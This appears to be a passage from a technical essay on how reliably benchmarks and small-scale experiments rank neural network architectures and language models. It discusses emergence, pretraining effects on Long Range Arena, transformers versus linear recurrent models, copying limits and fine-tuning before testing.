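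A third experiment, on turning English statements into questions, shows how networks that behave very differently could have the same mean score. Three-layer networks scored around 70% with most seeds. Six-layer networks scored 100% with most seeds and 0% with some, because those that scored 0% had consistently learned a wrong rule. If 70% of the six-layer networks had learned the right rule, their mean would have matched that of the three-layer networks, none of which had mastered either rule.

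In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in fully pretrained Pythia models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, but at smaller sizes some models never did. The training step at which a model learned it varied widely, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

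Within a single training run, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the network. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy just after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it. This recovered most of the gain, so the earlier copy mainly lacked the patterns and could already use them once they were supplied. The researchers mostly tested one prompt at a time because the jump came at slightly different steps for similar prompts, and averaging over many prompts would make it look smoother.

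Researchers trained small transformers on a task in which each output bit is the parity of three of sixteen input bits. The networks learned the output bits in separate jumps, in an order that depended on the seed. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right input bits, the same networks learned the whole task almost at once, so they had already been large enough to learn it. Adding attention heads made learning more efficient, which suggests that larger models acquire some skills earlier because they find the relevant patterns sooner, not because smaller models cannot represent them.

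### Problems on which larger models do worse

A larger model can also score lower than a smaller one. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. Small models beat large ones on 115 of the problems (7.7%), by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

Hakim suspected that the large models made errors because they wrote too much. He gave three small and four large models these 115 problems again, with instructions to answer briefly.

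| Instruction | Small models | Large models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Answer briefly | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Give only the answer | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

Brevity narrowed the gap but did not reverse it overall, despite the paper's title. The order reversed on two of the five benchmarks, GSM8K (maths word problems) and the science part of MMLU, which together supplied only 24 of the 115 problems. The gap grew slightly on a reading-comprehension benchmark.

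Some of the narrowing probably comes from how Hakim selected the problems and models, rather than from length. Hakim picked problems on which the large models had done badly with the original prompt, and picked large models for the second experiment partly because they seemed especially prone to overthinking. Some of the large models' failures would have been accidents of the original wording, so almost any change of prompt should help them. The small models would likewise lose some lucky successes, but they lost only 3.1 points, so selection is unlikely to explain all of the narrowing.

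Besides limiting length, the brief prompts told the model to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. The original prompt did not, yet the scoring counted any answer without a recognizable letter as wrong. A better control would have asked for a letter without limiting the length.

Whatever the cause, the weights were the same under every prompt. If a large model solves a problem only with the brief prompt, and guessing can't explain it, the model had already learned the capacity and the original prompt did not bring it out. The low scores therefore reflect, at least in part, how these models tend to answer, and are poor evidence that they lost an ability as they grew. Hakim did not try the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems, including 715 on which the large models were already ahead, so the experiment does not show that large models should always answer briefly.

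### When failure at small scale is evidence about large scale

In a test called Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it in the one-example setting, even with 175 billion weights, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which also predicts text from left to right, later scored clearly above chance with 540 billion weights. The lack of improvement over several orders of magnitude of compute was therefore weak evidence of a limit on what such models can learn.

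Models that failed at a task were not always too small. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion weights did not, possibly because PaLM was trained on better data.

Failure at small scale is much stronger evidence about larger networks when the obstacle does not shrink as the network grows. The clearest case here is the gradient bound for hidden parities, which remains however wide or deep the network is. In Zhao's experiments, making one-layer networks wider also never helped, but adding layers did.

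A small model's failure is also evidence that a larger model will fail if both reach the same loss on the same data, since Du's results suggest they should then perform about equally. This condition is rarely met, because people usually build larger models to reach a lower loss.

In other cases the evidence depends on how researchers looked for the ability. If the probability of the right answer is rising while the score stays at zero, the failure is probably temporary. If training succeeds with some random seeds, the network is already large enough. If fine-tuning on the task makes the ability appear at a smaller size, the original training was at least part of the obstacle. If none of these signs appears, even after careful tuning and with several prompts, the small models lack the ability under that kind of training. Larger models may still acquire it, because in Du's exam results the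 probability of the right answer was also flat until the loss reached the threshold.

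## Do rankings of architectures survive a change of pretraining, data and budget?

Researchers usually rank architectures by training a small version of each in the same way, so a ranking can have all the problems of a small test. Tuning each classifier separately changed the order of the best ones in NAS-Bench-201, and on Even Pairs, one of the formal-language tasks, the ranking of transformers and recurrent networks reversed when the set-up changed. Pretraining, the amount of data and the training budget can also change rankings, although a few differences between architectures have survived every change so far.

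### Pretraining on the test's own data

Long Range Arena, a benchmark from 2020, measures how well networks connect distant parts of a long input. In ListOps, the network evaluates nested operations on lists of numbers. In Text, it reads a film review one character at a time and judges whether it is positive. In Retrieval, it compares two documents, also one character at a time. Image uses CIFAR-10 pictures flattened into a row of grey pixels. In Pathfinder and PathX, the network traces lines through pictures that are also flattened into rows.

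In the original results, a transformer averaged 53.7% and did no better than guessing on PathX. S4, a later architecture, averaged 86.1%. Many researchers cited the transformer's low scores as a reason to develop alternatives.

S4 is a state space model, a recurrent network whose state $x$ changes linearly with each input $u$ and produces an output $y$:

$$x_n = A\,x_{n-1} + B\,u_n, \qquad y_n = C\,x_n.$$

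An input from $k$ steps ago affects the output through $CA^kB$. If $A$ shrank the state by 1% per step, an input from 1,000 steps ago would keep only about 0.004% of its effect. S4 uses a form and starting values for $A$ that make this effect fade slowly. It therefore starts with a bias towards distant connections that a transformer has to learn from the data.

All these networks had trained from random weights, on labels alone. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, added a pretraining stage that used no new data. They hid part of each training input and trained the network to fill in the gaps, then trained it on the labels as usual. They hid half the pixels in the visual tasks, 15% of the characters in the text tasks and 10% of the symbols in ListOps. With the model sizes of 2020, pretraining raised the transformer's average from 53.7% to 81.3%.

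They then compared S4 with larger transformers that used rotary position encodings (RoPE):

| Task | Input length | Transformer, from scratch | S4, from scratch | Transformer, pretrained | S4, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 2,000 | 47.9 | 59.6 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| Text | up to 2,048 | 79.1 | 86.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
| Retrieval | two of up to 4,000 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 88.7 |
| Image | 1,024 | 75.0 | 88.7 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
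| Pathfinder | 1,024 | 76.6 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.9 |
| PathX | 16,384 | 84.7 | 96.4 | 93.0 | 96.9 |
| *Published average* | | *74.28* | *86.09* | *86.21* | *86.75* |

With pretraining, S4's lead shrank from 11.8 points (86.09 against 74.28) to 0.5 (86.75 against 86.21). The six scores for pretrained S4 average 86.93, not 86.75, which would make the remaining lead 0.7 points, still far below 11.8.

Pretraining also uses extra compute, so Amos and colleagues ran a control on two of the tasks. They fixed the total number of passes through the data at 150 for Image and 30 for Text, and used 20% to 60% of them for pretraining. The transformer still rose from 75% to at least 84% on Image, and from 79% to at least 90% on Text. S4 hardly changed on Image and gained one or two points on Text. With the total fixed, S4's lead on Image fell from about 13 points to 3, and the transformer overtook it on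 Text.

S4 kept some of its advantage after pretraining. It led by four points on PathX, where the team had to restrict the transformer's attention to nearby blocks to save compute. On a version of PathX with 65,536 pixels, the transformer needed too much compute to run, while pretraining raised S4 from 68% to 87%. On recordings of spoken commands, pretraining cut S4's lead from 9.2 points to 5.0 when the networks could process the audio in both directions, but left it at about 9 when they could process it only forwards. On Image, the gap after pretraining was 9 points for networks with 100,000 weights, but only 2 points for networks with 10 million.

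The kind of pretraining data also mattered. Starting from Pythia weights, which were pretrained on ordinary text, raised a transformer's average on the five shorter tasks from 62.8% to 71.6%. The rotary transformer reached 84.9% after pretraining on the tasks' own inputs. Part of this gap may arise because the tasks use single characters and pixels as inputs, which Pythia had not trained on.

Both rankings are sound answers to different questions. S4 learns long-range dependencies from labels more readily than a transformer does. But many researchers concluded that transformers are poorly suited to tasks with such dependencies, and that conclusion depended on a training regime that few people use.

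### Differences that appear only with a trillion tokens

Allen-Zhu (2026), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, varied the budget instead. An earlier part of the project had compared language models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. After careful tuning, most differences between architectures were no larger than the variation between random seeds. Part 4.2 trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion weights, on one trillion tokens each (two trillion for some of the smallest).

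The models were transformers and three kinds of "linear" model, which are recurrent networks with a memory of fixed size. Gated linear attention (GLA), the simplest, keeps a matrix $S$ as its memory. Each token supplies a key $k$, which serves as a label, and a value $v$, which is the content to store. GLA fades the old memory and adds the new pair. Gated DeltaNet first looks up what the memory already returns for the key, and writes only the correction:

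$$\text{GLA: } S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{DeltaNet: } S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

The third, Mamba2, is a state space model whose $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the input.

Allen-Zhu trained each design with and without Canon layers, a cheap addition that mixes every token's vector $h_t$ with those of its three predecessors:

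$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}.$$

Here $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and the four vectors $w_j$ are learned during training. Canon layers add less than 0.2% to the number of weights. The transformers with Canon layers also applied RoPE to only a quarter of each attention head, so their results reflect both changes.

To compare the designs fairly, Allen-Zhu trained each configuration at its two or three best learning rates from a wider search. Models of the same size shared the data, data order, seed, tokenizer, depth and width, and the linear models also had equal memory. Allen-Zhu compared whole training curves as well as final scores, because MMLU accuracy can move by two or three points between checkpoints of the same model. He did not repeat runs with different seeds, because a single run of the largest size costs roughly $100,000.

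The table gives average scores on 13 standard benchmarks after training on one trillion tokens. GLA and DeltaNet appear in improved versions, with a smaller output gate and more weights elsewhere in the layer.

| Weights | Transformer | with Canon | GLA | with Canon | DeltaNet | with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 56.9 | 59.7 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| 3 billion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 64.2 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
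| 8 billion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.2 |

In all eight pairs of transformers that shared a size, budget and learning rate, the one with Canon layers outperformed the plain one. If Canon layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen about once in 256 tries. The largest transformer with Canon layers also reached the plain one's final MMLU accuracy with about 28% fewer tokens. The earlier experiment therefore found no gain because it was too insensitive to detect one. The later experiment used both more tokens and a better text collection, so Allen-Zhu cannot say which change made the gain detectable.

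The ranking of the linear models depended on Canon layers, which mix nearby tokens directly and have little to do with the models' memories. DeltaNet beat GLA at every size without Canon layers, but when both models had them, their scores were within 0.3 points of each other and their training losses were almost the same. Most of DeltaNet's advantage on these benchmarks therefore seems to have come from mixing nearby tokens.

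### A skill that the averages leave out

By these averages, linear models look at least as good as transformers. Allen-Zhu then gave every model five sentences that each state a person's year of birth, scattered them through unrelated Wikipedia text, and tested whether the model could complete one of the sentences again. Guessing among the five years would score 20%. At 8 billion weights the results were:

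| Tokens of unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon | at most 50.2% |

At 500 tokens, the large linear models could do the task, but not reliably, while the weakest of the small ones scored only 72.5%. Lack of memory cannot be the reason, because each block of an 8-billion-weight linear model stores about a million numbers, far more than five names and years require. Allen-Zhu acknowledges that much longer training or better data might close the gap.

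Another common retrieval test, which hides one odd sentence about a "special magic number" in ordinary text, did not reveal the problem. With 500 tokens, every model scored above 99%. The odd sentence stands out, so a network can learn to store it and ignore the rest, whereas a birth date looks much like the text around it.

Harder questions also failed to separate the designs, because nearly every model was guessing. In one test, the model reads one person's birth year, reads that a second person was born in the same year, and must combine the two facts. Guessing scores 33%. Only the largest transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of unrelated text. Scores near chance don't show which architecture would learn the skill fastest.

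Small synthetic tasks avoid both problems because the experimenter can include examples of the skill in the training data and adjust the difficulty until scores fall between chance and perfect. In the earlier part of the project, networks with under 100 million weights trained on chains of lookups. Transformers with Canon layers soon became almost perfect, while linear models with Canon layers struggled to reach 99% on chains of one or two steps. Each of these runs takes between a hundredth and a thousandth of the compute of a large run.

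The large runs confirmed five of the seven findings that Allen-Zhu lists from the small tasks. The evidence for the sixth, on output gates, comes from runs that the study does not report. The seventh, on chains of lookups, remains untested because no large model learned the skill. This is a good record, although the same researcher designed the tasks, the Canon layers and the test of the predictions. Rankings from synthetic tasks also reflect how well architectures learn from plentiful direct examples, which ordinary web text may not supply.

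Pretraining loss cannot replace such tests. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *How does Architecture Influence the Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?*, compared ordinary transformers with versions whose feed-forward layers were eight times wider. After training to a similar loss on the same data, the wider versions did worse on most downstream tasks. Lourie's team had found that two designs had equal accuracy at equal loss, but those designs were much more similar to each other.

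### Images: convolutional networks and transformers

Researchers had a similar dispute earlier about image recognition. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every place in a picture, so it can recognize a pattern wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and treats them like the words of a text. It has to learn from data that neighbouring patches belong together.

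*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer and compared it with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. ResNets did better after pretraining on smaller sets of pictures, but they stopped improving sooner as the amount of data grew. The transformers did better after pretraining on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million pictures. The paper concluded that the built-in bias of convolutions is useful when data are scarce, but that with enough data, learning the patterns directly works as well or better.

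An invented example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose a convolutional network trained on $D$ million pictures has an error of $20 + 30/\sqrt{D}$ percent, and a transformer trained on the same pictures has an error of $15 + 60/\sqrt{D}$ percent. With 4 million pictures, the convolutional network has the lower error, 35% compared with 45%. The two tie at 36 million, and at 100 million the transformer has the lower error, 21% compared with 23%. Researchers who tested only one of these sizes would get a reliable ranking for that size and could easily mistake it for a general one.

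The reversal at large scale did not last. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a modernized convolutional network that matched or beat transformers of similar size, including after pretraining on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained another convolutional family on a still larger dataset, JFT-4B. Their networks matched the published results of vision transformers with similar compute budgets, and the best reached 90.4% on ImageNet. The comparison relied on published results, so the two kinds of network were not trained under a single protocol. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) reports that modern training procedures bring the accuracy of even the older ResNets close to that of transformers.

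The finding that convolutions help when data are scarce has held up better than the finding that transformers outperform them when data are plentiful. Part of the transformers' lead in 2020 seems to have come from comparing a new design with an older one that could still be improved.

### Copying with a fixed memory

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit that no training can remove. Consider any model that reads a string into a memory of $b$ bits and must then write the string out again. What it writes depends only on what is in its memory, so it can produce at most $2^b$ different outputs. There are $K^L$ strings of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of size $K$. On random strings, the share it copies correctly is therefore at most

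$$\frac{2^b}{K^L} = 2^{\,b - L\log_2 K}.$$

A random string of 1,000 letters contains about 4,700 bits. A model whose memory is ten bits too small can copy at most one such string in 1,024, and every further missing bit halves that share. This limit applies to LSTMs, S4, Mamba and every other design with a fixed-size memory, whatever their weights. A transformer is not bound by this limit because it keeps all the earlier tokens available, so its memory grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies long random strings. At each step, it finds the last few symbols it wrote in the original string and writes the symbol that came next.

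In practice, strings are often far too short to reach the limit. A thousand 32-bit numbers can store about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The team therefore also ran experiments, most of them with strings that would fit in memory. Transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, the forerunner of Mamba2, to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, when both had about 160 million weights. The team also tested pretrained Pythia transformers and Mamba models on looking up a number in a phone book given in the prompt. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer (410 million weights) beat the largest Mamba (2.8 billion), even though the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

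Mamba beat some transformers on a version of this kind of task that put the item to look up before the string instead of after it. With that order, a model could search for the item and ignore everything else. Mamba generalized perfectly to longer strings, and transformers with two of the common position encodings did worse.

### Retraining the recurrent models

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) showed in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* that the experimental gap between transformers and Mamba, unlike the proof, depends partly on tuning. They did over 3,000 training runs on copying and on associative recall, in which a network reads pairs such as "A 6, C 7" and must later answer 7 when it sees C. Two-layer transformers succeeded at a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range and had near-zero accuracy outside it. An earlier study had tried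 too few rates to find that range.

The shape of the network mattered as much. On the copying task, they compared these models:

| Model | Layers | Width | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Researchers who match Mamba to a transformer's number of weights by adding layers would conclude that it cannot copy these strings, while those who widen it would find that it copies them as well as the transformer does. If each layer's memory is proportional to its width, the wide model that succeeded had less total memory than the deep one that failed, so the memory limit does not explain the failure.

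Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the two families differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can express. This is convincing for strings that fit in memory, but the proof still applies to longer ones. Limited expressive capacity may also explain why their one-layer transformers scored 2% on associative recall and did not improve with width, while one-layer Mamba scored 99%. Adding a short convolution, which mixes nearby tokens much as a Canon layer does, raised the one-layer transformer to 99%.

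A little extra training can also remove a weakness that looks built into an architecture. Mamba models that train on 2,048 tokens at a time often predict text much worse beyond that length, and transformers have a similar problem with positions beyond their training length. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, traced Mamba's problem to training that always starts from an empty state, so the network never trains on the states that arise later in a long text. They instead started each training text from the state left over from a different text. After 500 steps of this, about 0.1% of the original training, the models predicted text up to 128,000 tokens long without the decline.

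Longer training helped cause one small Mamba-2 model's failure to generalize to longer text. The model could do so early in training and lost the ability only after training on more than 7.5 times the data that standard scaling rules recommend for its size. A comparison with another architecture could therefore change depending on when each model stopped training.

The remedy worked less well for copying. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained small Mamba-2 models from scratch on strings of 50 to 100 symbols and tested them on strings of 300. Their method raised the share of correct symbols from 27% to 47%.

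### Which rankings are stable?

A ranking is most secure when it follows from a proof that holds for every setting of the weights, as with copying. To be this certain, the claim has to be narrow. The copying proof covers only strings too long for the memory and leaves open what happens with shorter ones.

Rankings that reflect inductive bias hold under more limited conditions. S4 has an advantage on long-range dependencies and convolutions have one on small image datasets, but both advantages depend on how much the network must learn for itself. Pretraining or more data can teach a network what another architecture has built in, so the gap tends to shrink as either increases. Such a ranking is useful to someone whose data resemble those in the experiment.

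Rankings by average benchmark score are the least stable. The designs in Allen-Zhu's study differ by about one point, while Nvidia found that changing only the training text could move a similar average by seven points for a transformer of fixed size and budget. A one-point difference between two models is weak evidence about their architectures unless they were trained on the same data and each was tuned separately.

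The transformers' advantage in retrieving details from the prompt appeared in small networks trained from scratch, in pretrained Pythia and Mamba models, and in Allen-Zhu's carefully matched models with up to 8 billion weights. This agreement makes it more credible than a lead on any single benchmark. But no proof shows that it must exist at these lengths, and on small tasks Okpekpe and Orvieto removed it by changing the learning rate and the width. It may be a lasting difference in how easily the two designs learn to retrieve, or it may shrink once linear models train longer on data where retrieval helps.

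## Can models with different training histories be ranked fairly?

Allen-Zhu could compare architectures on equal terms because he trained every model himself on the same text. People who compare finished language models can rarely do this, because developers train on different and often secret data. A model with a higher score may be better in general, or may only have had more practice on questions like those in the test. Some researchers have tried to remove differences in practice by giving every model the same extra training before testing it. Their experiments are also relevant to whether models can be ranked by ability independently of any particular training.

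### Practice on the kind of question in the test

Researchers regard training a model on a benchmark's questions before testing it on them as cheating. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes a more accepted practice, called training on the test task. Developers may add questions and answers to the pretraining text, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores, without using any question from the test itself. Since late 2023, technical reports on several models, including Qwen and Llama 3, have mentioned such choices.

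The team tested 56 base models, meaning models that have had only pretraining, with 70 million to 70 billion weights. They used MMLU and GSM8K, two of the most influential benchmarks of the time, and compared models trained before November 2023 with models trained later. Because the newer models might simply have had more compute, the team fitted this equation to the scores:

$$\text{accuracy} = r + \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta\cdot\text{new} + \varepsilon.$$

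Here $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining, which the team estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Accuracy stays at $r$ until $\log C$ reaches $c$, the point of emergence, and then rises by $\alpha$ for each unit increase in $\log C$. The variable "new" is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average difference in accuracy between newer and older models with equal compute. The last term is random noise.

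The newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. This removed the lead on both benchmarks. On MMLU, the older models were now ahead by an estimated half a point, which was far from statistically significant. Accuracy still rose with compute, so the fine-tuning had not simply brought every model to the same score.

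The fine-tuning settings might have suited the older models better. To check, the researchers gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and kept the original rates for the older models. The estimated gap on MMLU moved only from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones.

### Recreating the gap on purpose

Nobody outside the companies can inspect most of the pretraining data, so the evidence that newer models had more practice on the tasks is indirect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore reproduced the gap using only older models. They kept a copy of each model unchanged and fine-tuned a second copy of the larger ones on the task data. The fine-tuned copies led the unchanged ones by slightly more than the real newer models had led the older ones. When the team then fine-tuned both groups, the lead disappeared. Because practice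 was the only difference between the groups, the experiment shows that equal preparation can remove an advantage that came from practice.

Another experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation of the text. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the team rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, which lists the options and asks for a letter, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the team switched that test to the cloze format. If the newer models had memorized the questions, they should have led in both formats. They were therefore better at answering questions in the multiple-choice format, but did not necessarily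 have more knowledge.

Equal preparation changed the ranking of the 56 models considerably. On GSM8K, models moved by 7.7 places on average, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, they moved by 4.8 places on average and by 16 at most. In the direct tests, the Qwen 1.5 family beat Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, and the Pythia models did no better than chance at any size. After equal preparation, all three families followed nearly the same trend.

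Fine-tuning also moved the point of emergence. The older models started to beat chance on MMLU at about $10^{22}$ operations of pretraining, the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations, the scale of the Pythia model with 410 million weights, which is about 17 times less compute. Like Du's team, the researchers found that switching to the Brier score did not remove the jump on MMLU. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. Much of this famous case of emergence therefore depended on when models learned to handle the question format.

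The researchers do not want a ban on training on the test task, which they think nobody could enforce. They cite the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage and the organizers responded by letting everyone train that way. The drawback of doing the same with models is that fine-tuning takes much more computation than testing. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours of processor time, compared with 400 hours for the tests.

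### Do different benchmarks then agree?

If equal preparation reveals something general about models, they should rank in much the same order whichever test they are prepared for. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) checked this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which range from grammar and common sense to medicine and maths. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and tried three learning rates for each.

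They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether two benchmarks put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Four models P, Q, R and S form six pairs. If one benchmark ranks them P, Q, R, S and another ranks them Q, P, R, S, five pairs are in the same order and one, P and Q, is reversed, so Kendall's $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$. If the second benchmark also swaps R and S, $\tau = (4-2)/6 = 0.33$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average.

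The average tau between two benchmarks was 0.52 in direct tests and 0.76 with equal preparation, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This means that two benchmarks disagreed, on average, about the order of 24% of model pairs in direct tests and 12% with equal preparation. The improvement remained (0.58 to 0.77) when the team counted statistically insignificant differences as ties, so changes in the order of nearly tied models don't fully explain it. Agreement changed most visibly for a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

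In the direct tests, even benchmarks for the same skill ranked models differently. The rankings on the two maths benchmarks agreed with a tau of only 0.55, which rose to 0.84 after the models had equal preparation. This matters to anyone who chooses a model by the benchmark closest to their own use, because without equal preparation even a similar benchmark may rank the models differently.

Zhang and colleagues also put the scores in a table, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and looked for a single factor that would explain most of the variation. The best such factor explained 70% of the variance in the direct tests. After equal preparation it explained 86%, and 93% among the Qwen models alone. At 100%, one number per model would be enough to reconstruct the whole table. The researchers call what this factor measures the model's potential.

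To test whether fine-tuning had created this order or uncovered it, the team measured how well each model predicted text from 2025 before this fine-tuning. None of the models could have trained on that text. For base models, this ranking agreed with the later benchmark rankings with an average tau of 0.78, so the order was largely there already. For models that had already been instruction-tuned (fine-tuned on requests and good responses), tau was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning improves benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

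### What the harmony may owe to the choice of models and tests

The single factor tracks pretraining compute, which varies more than 5,000-fold among the models with public figures. Almost any sensible test will rank a good model with 14 billion weights above one with 70 million, so a sample like this tends to produce one dominant factor. This spread in compute cannot explain the improvement, since the direct tests used the same models, but the 86% partly reflects which models were sampled. Comparing models trained with equal compute on different data would be a harder test. The largest model in the study also has only 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest open models.

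The choice of benchmarks also affects how consistent the rankings look. Zhang and colleagues started with 37 benchmarks that had at least 1,000 training examples each, and dropped 13. They dropped seven because these require the model to write out text, which takes a lot of compute to test and is too hard for the smallest models. They dropped five more because over a fifth of the models did not improve after fine-tuning. Dropping those five favours the method, because it removes cases in which brief fine-tuning fails to prepare every model. In the direct tests, the ranking from the 13th benchmark dropped correlated negatively with those from almost all the others, so leaving it out probably made the direct tests look more consistent than they were. Most of the remaining 24 benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they share an answer format even where their subjects differ.

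There is less evidence for longer tasks. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) gave four base models the same 70,000 fine-tuning examples and tested them on 500 software problems. The models ranked in the same order before and after fine-tuning. However, four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the orders would match by chance about one time in 24, and the paper treats the result as a consistency check. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a weak correlation between base models' scores on common knowledge benchmarks and their performance after instruction tuning on HealthBench, a test of open-ended answers about health. This fits the finding that direct scores are poor predictors, but it does not show whether testing the models after equal preparation on some other task would have predicted their performance better.

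Outsiders also cannot use the method on many commercial models, because the companies do not easily allow fine-tuning. Many newer benchmarks have no training examples to prepare models with.

### Preparing a model on the test's own questions

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that the choice of data is a further difficulty with equal fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked solutions. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16% with the collection. Because they tested only one model, this does not show that the choice would change a ranking, which would stay the same if every model gained or lost the same amount. But a collection of solutions written by one model may well suit the style of some models more than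 others.

Their alternative uses reinforcement learning in two stages and needs no training set:

1. The model practises on one question with a known answer, which is enough to teach it the expected format.
2. The model then practises on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. For each question it writes 32 responses, and training rewards the responses that agree with the most common answer.

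The second stage trains models on the test questions, which resembles the cheating described above, but it does not use the correct answers. To check for overfitting, the researchers prepared models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same. On two maths benchmarks, their method raised the correlation between model rankings from 0.58 to 0.91, an improvement similar to the one Zhang and colleagues achieved with fine-tuning.

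They then turned to a popular claim, that further training with reinforcement learning or worked solutions greatly improves a model's reasoning. In published results, tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 percentage points. After Wang and Heckel prepared all of them in the same way, the gap almost vanished, and the base model did better than several of the tuned ones. A Llama model with 3 billion weights and Oat-Zero, a tuned version of it, gave similar results:

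| | MATH500, published | MATH500, after preparation | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Oat-Zero | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

If so little practice raised the base model's score to 40%, it cannot have been unable to do 99% of these problems in any meaningful sense. The tuned model's score fell slightly, perhaps because the published figures come from other teams, who may have used different prompts or allowed longer answers. This drop accounts for about 4 of the 44 points by which the gap on MATH500 narrowed, so nearly all of the change came from the base model's improvement.

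Versions of the Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, still had a consistent lead. So the method does not remove every difference between models, and this lead is better evidence of a real difference than any of the published scores.

The base models' preparation was reinforcement learning on maths problems, the same general kind of training that had produced many of the tuned models. The base models then scored as well as the tuned models, so a short course of this training was enough for them to catch up, but this doesn't show whether it taught them anything new.

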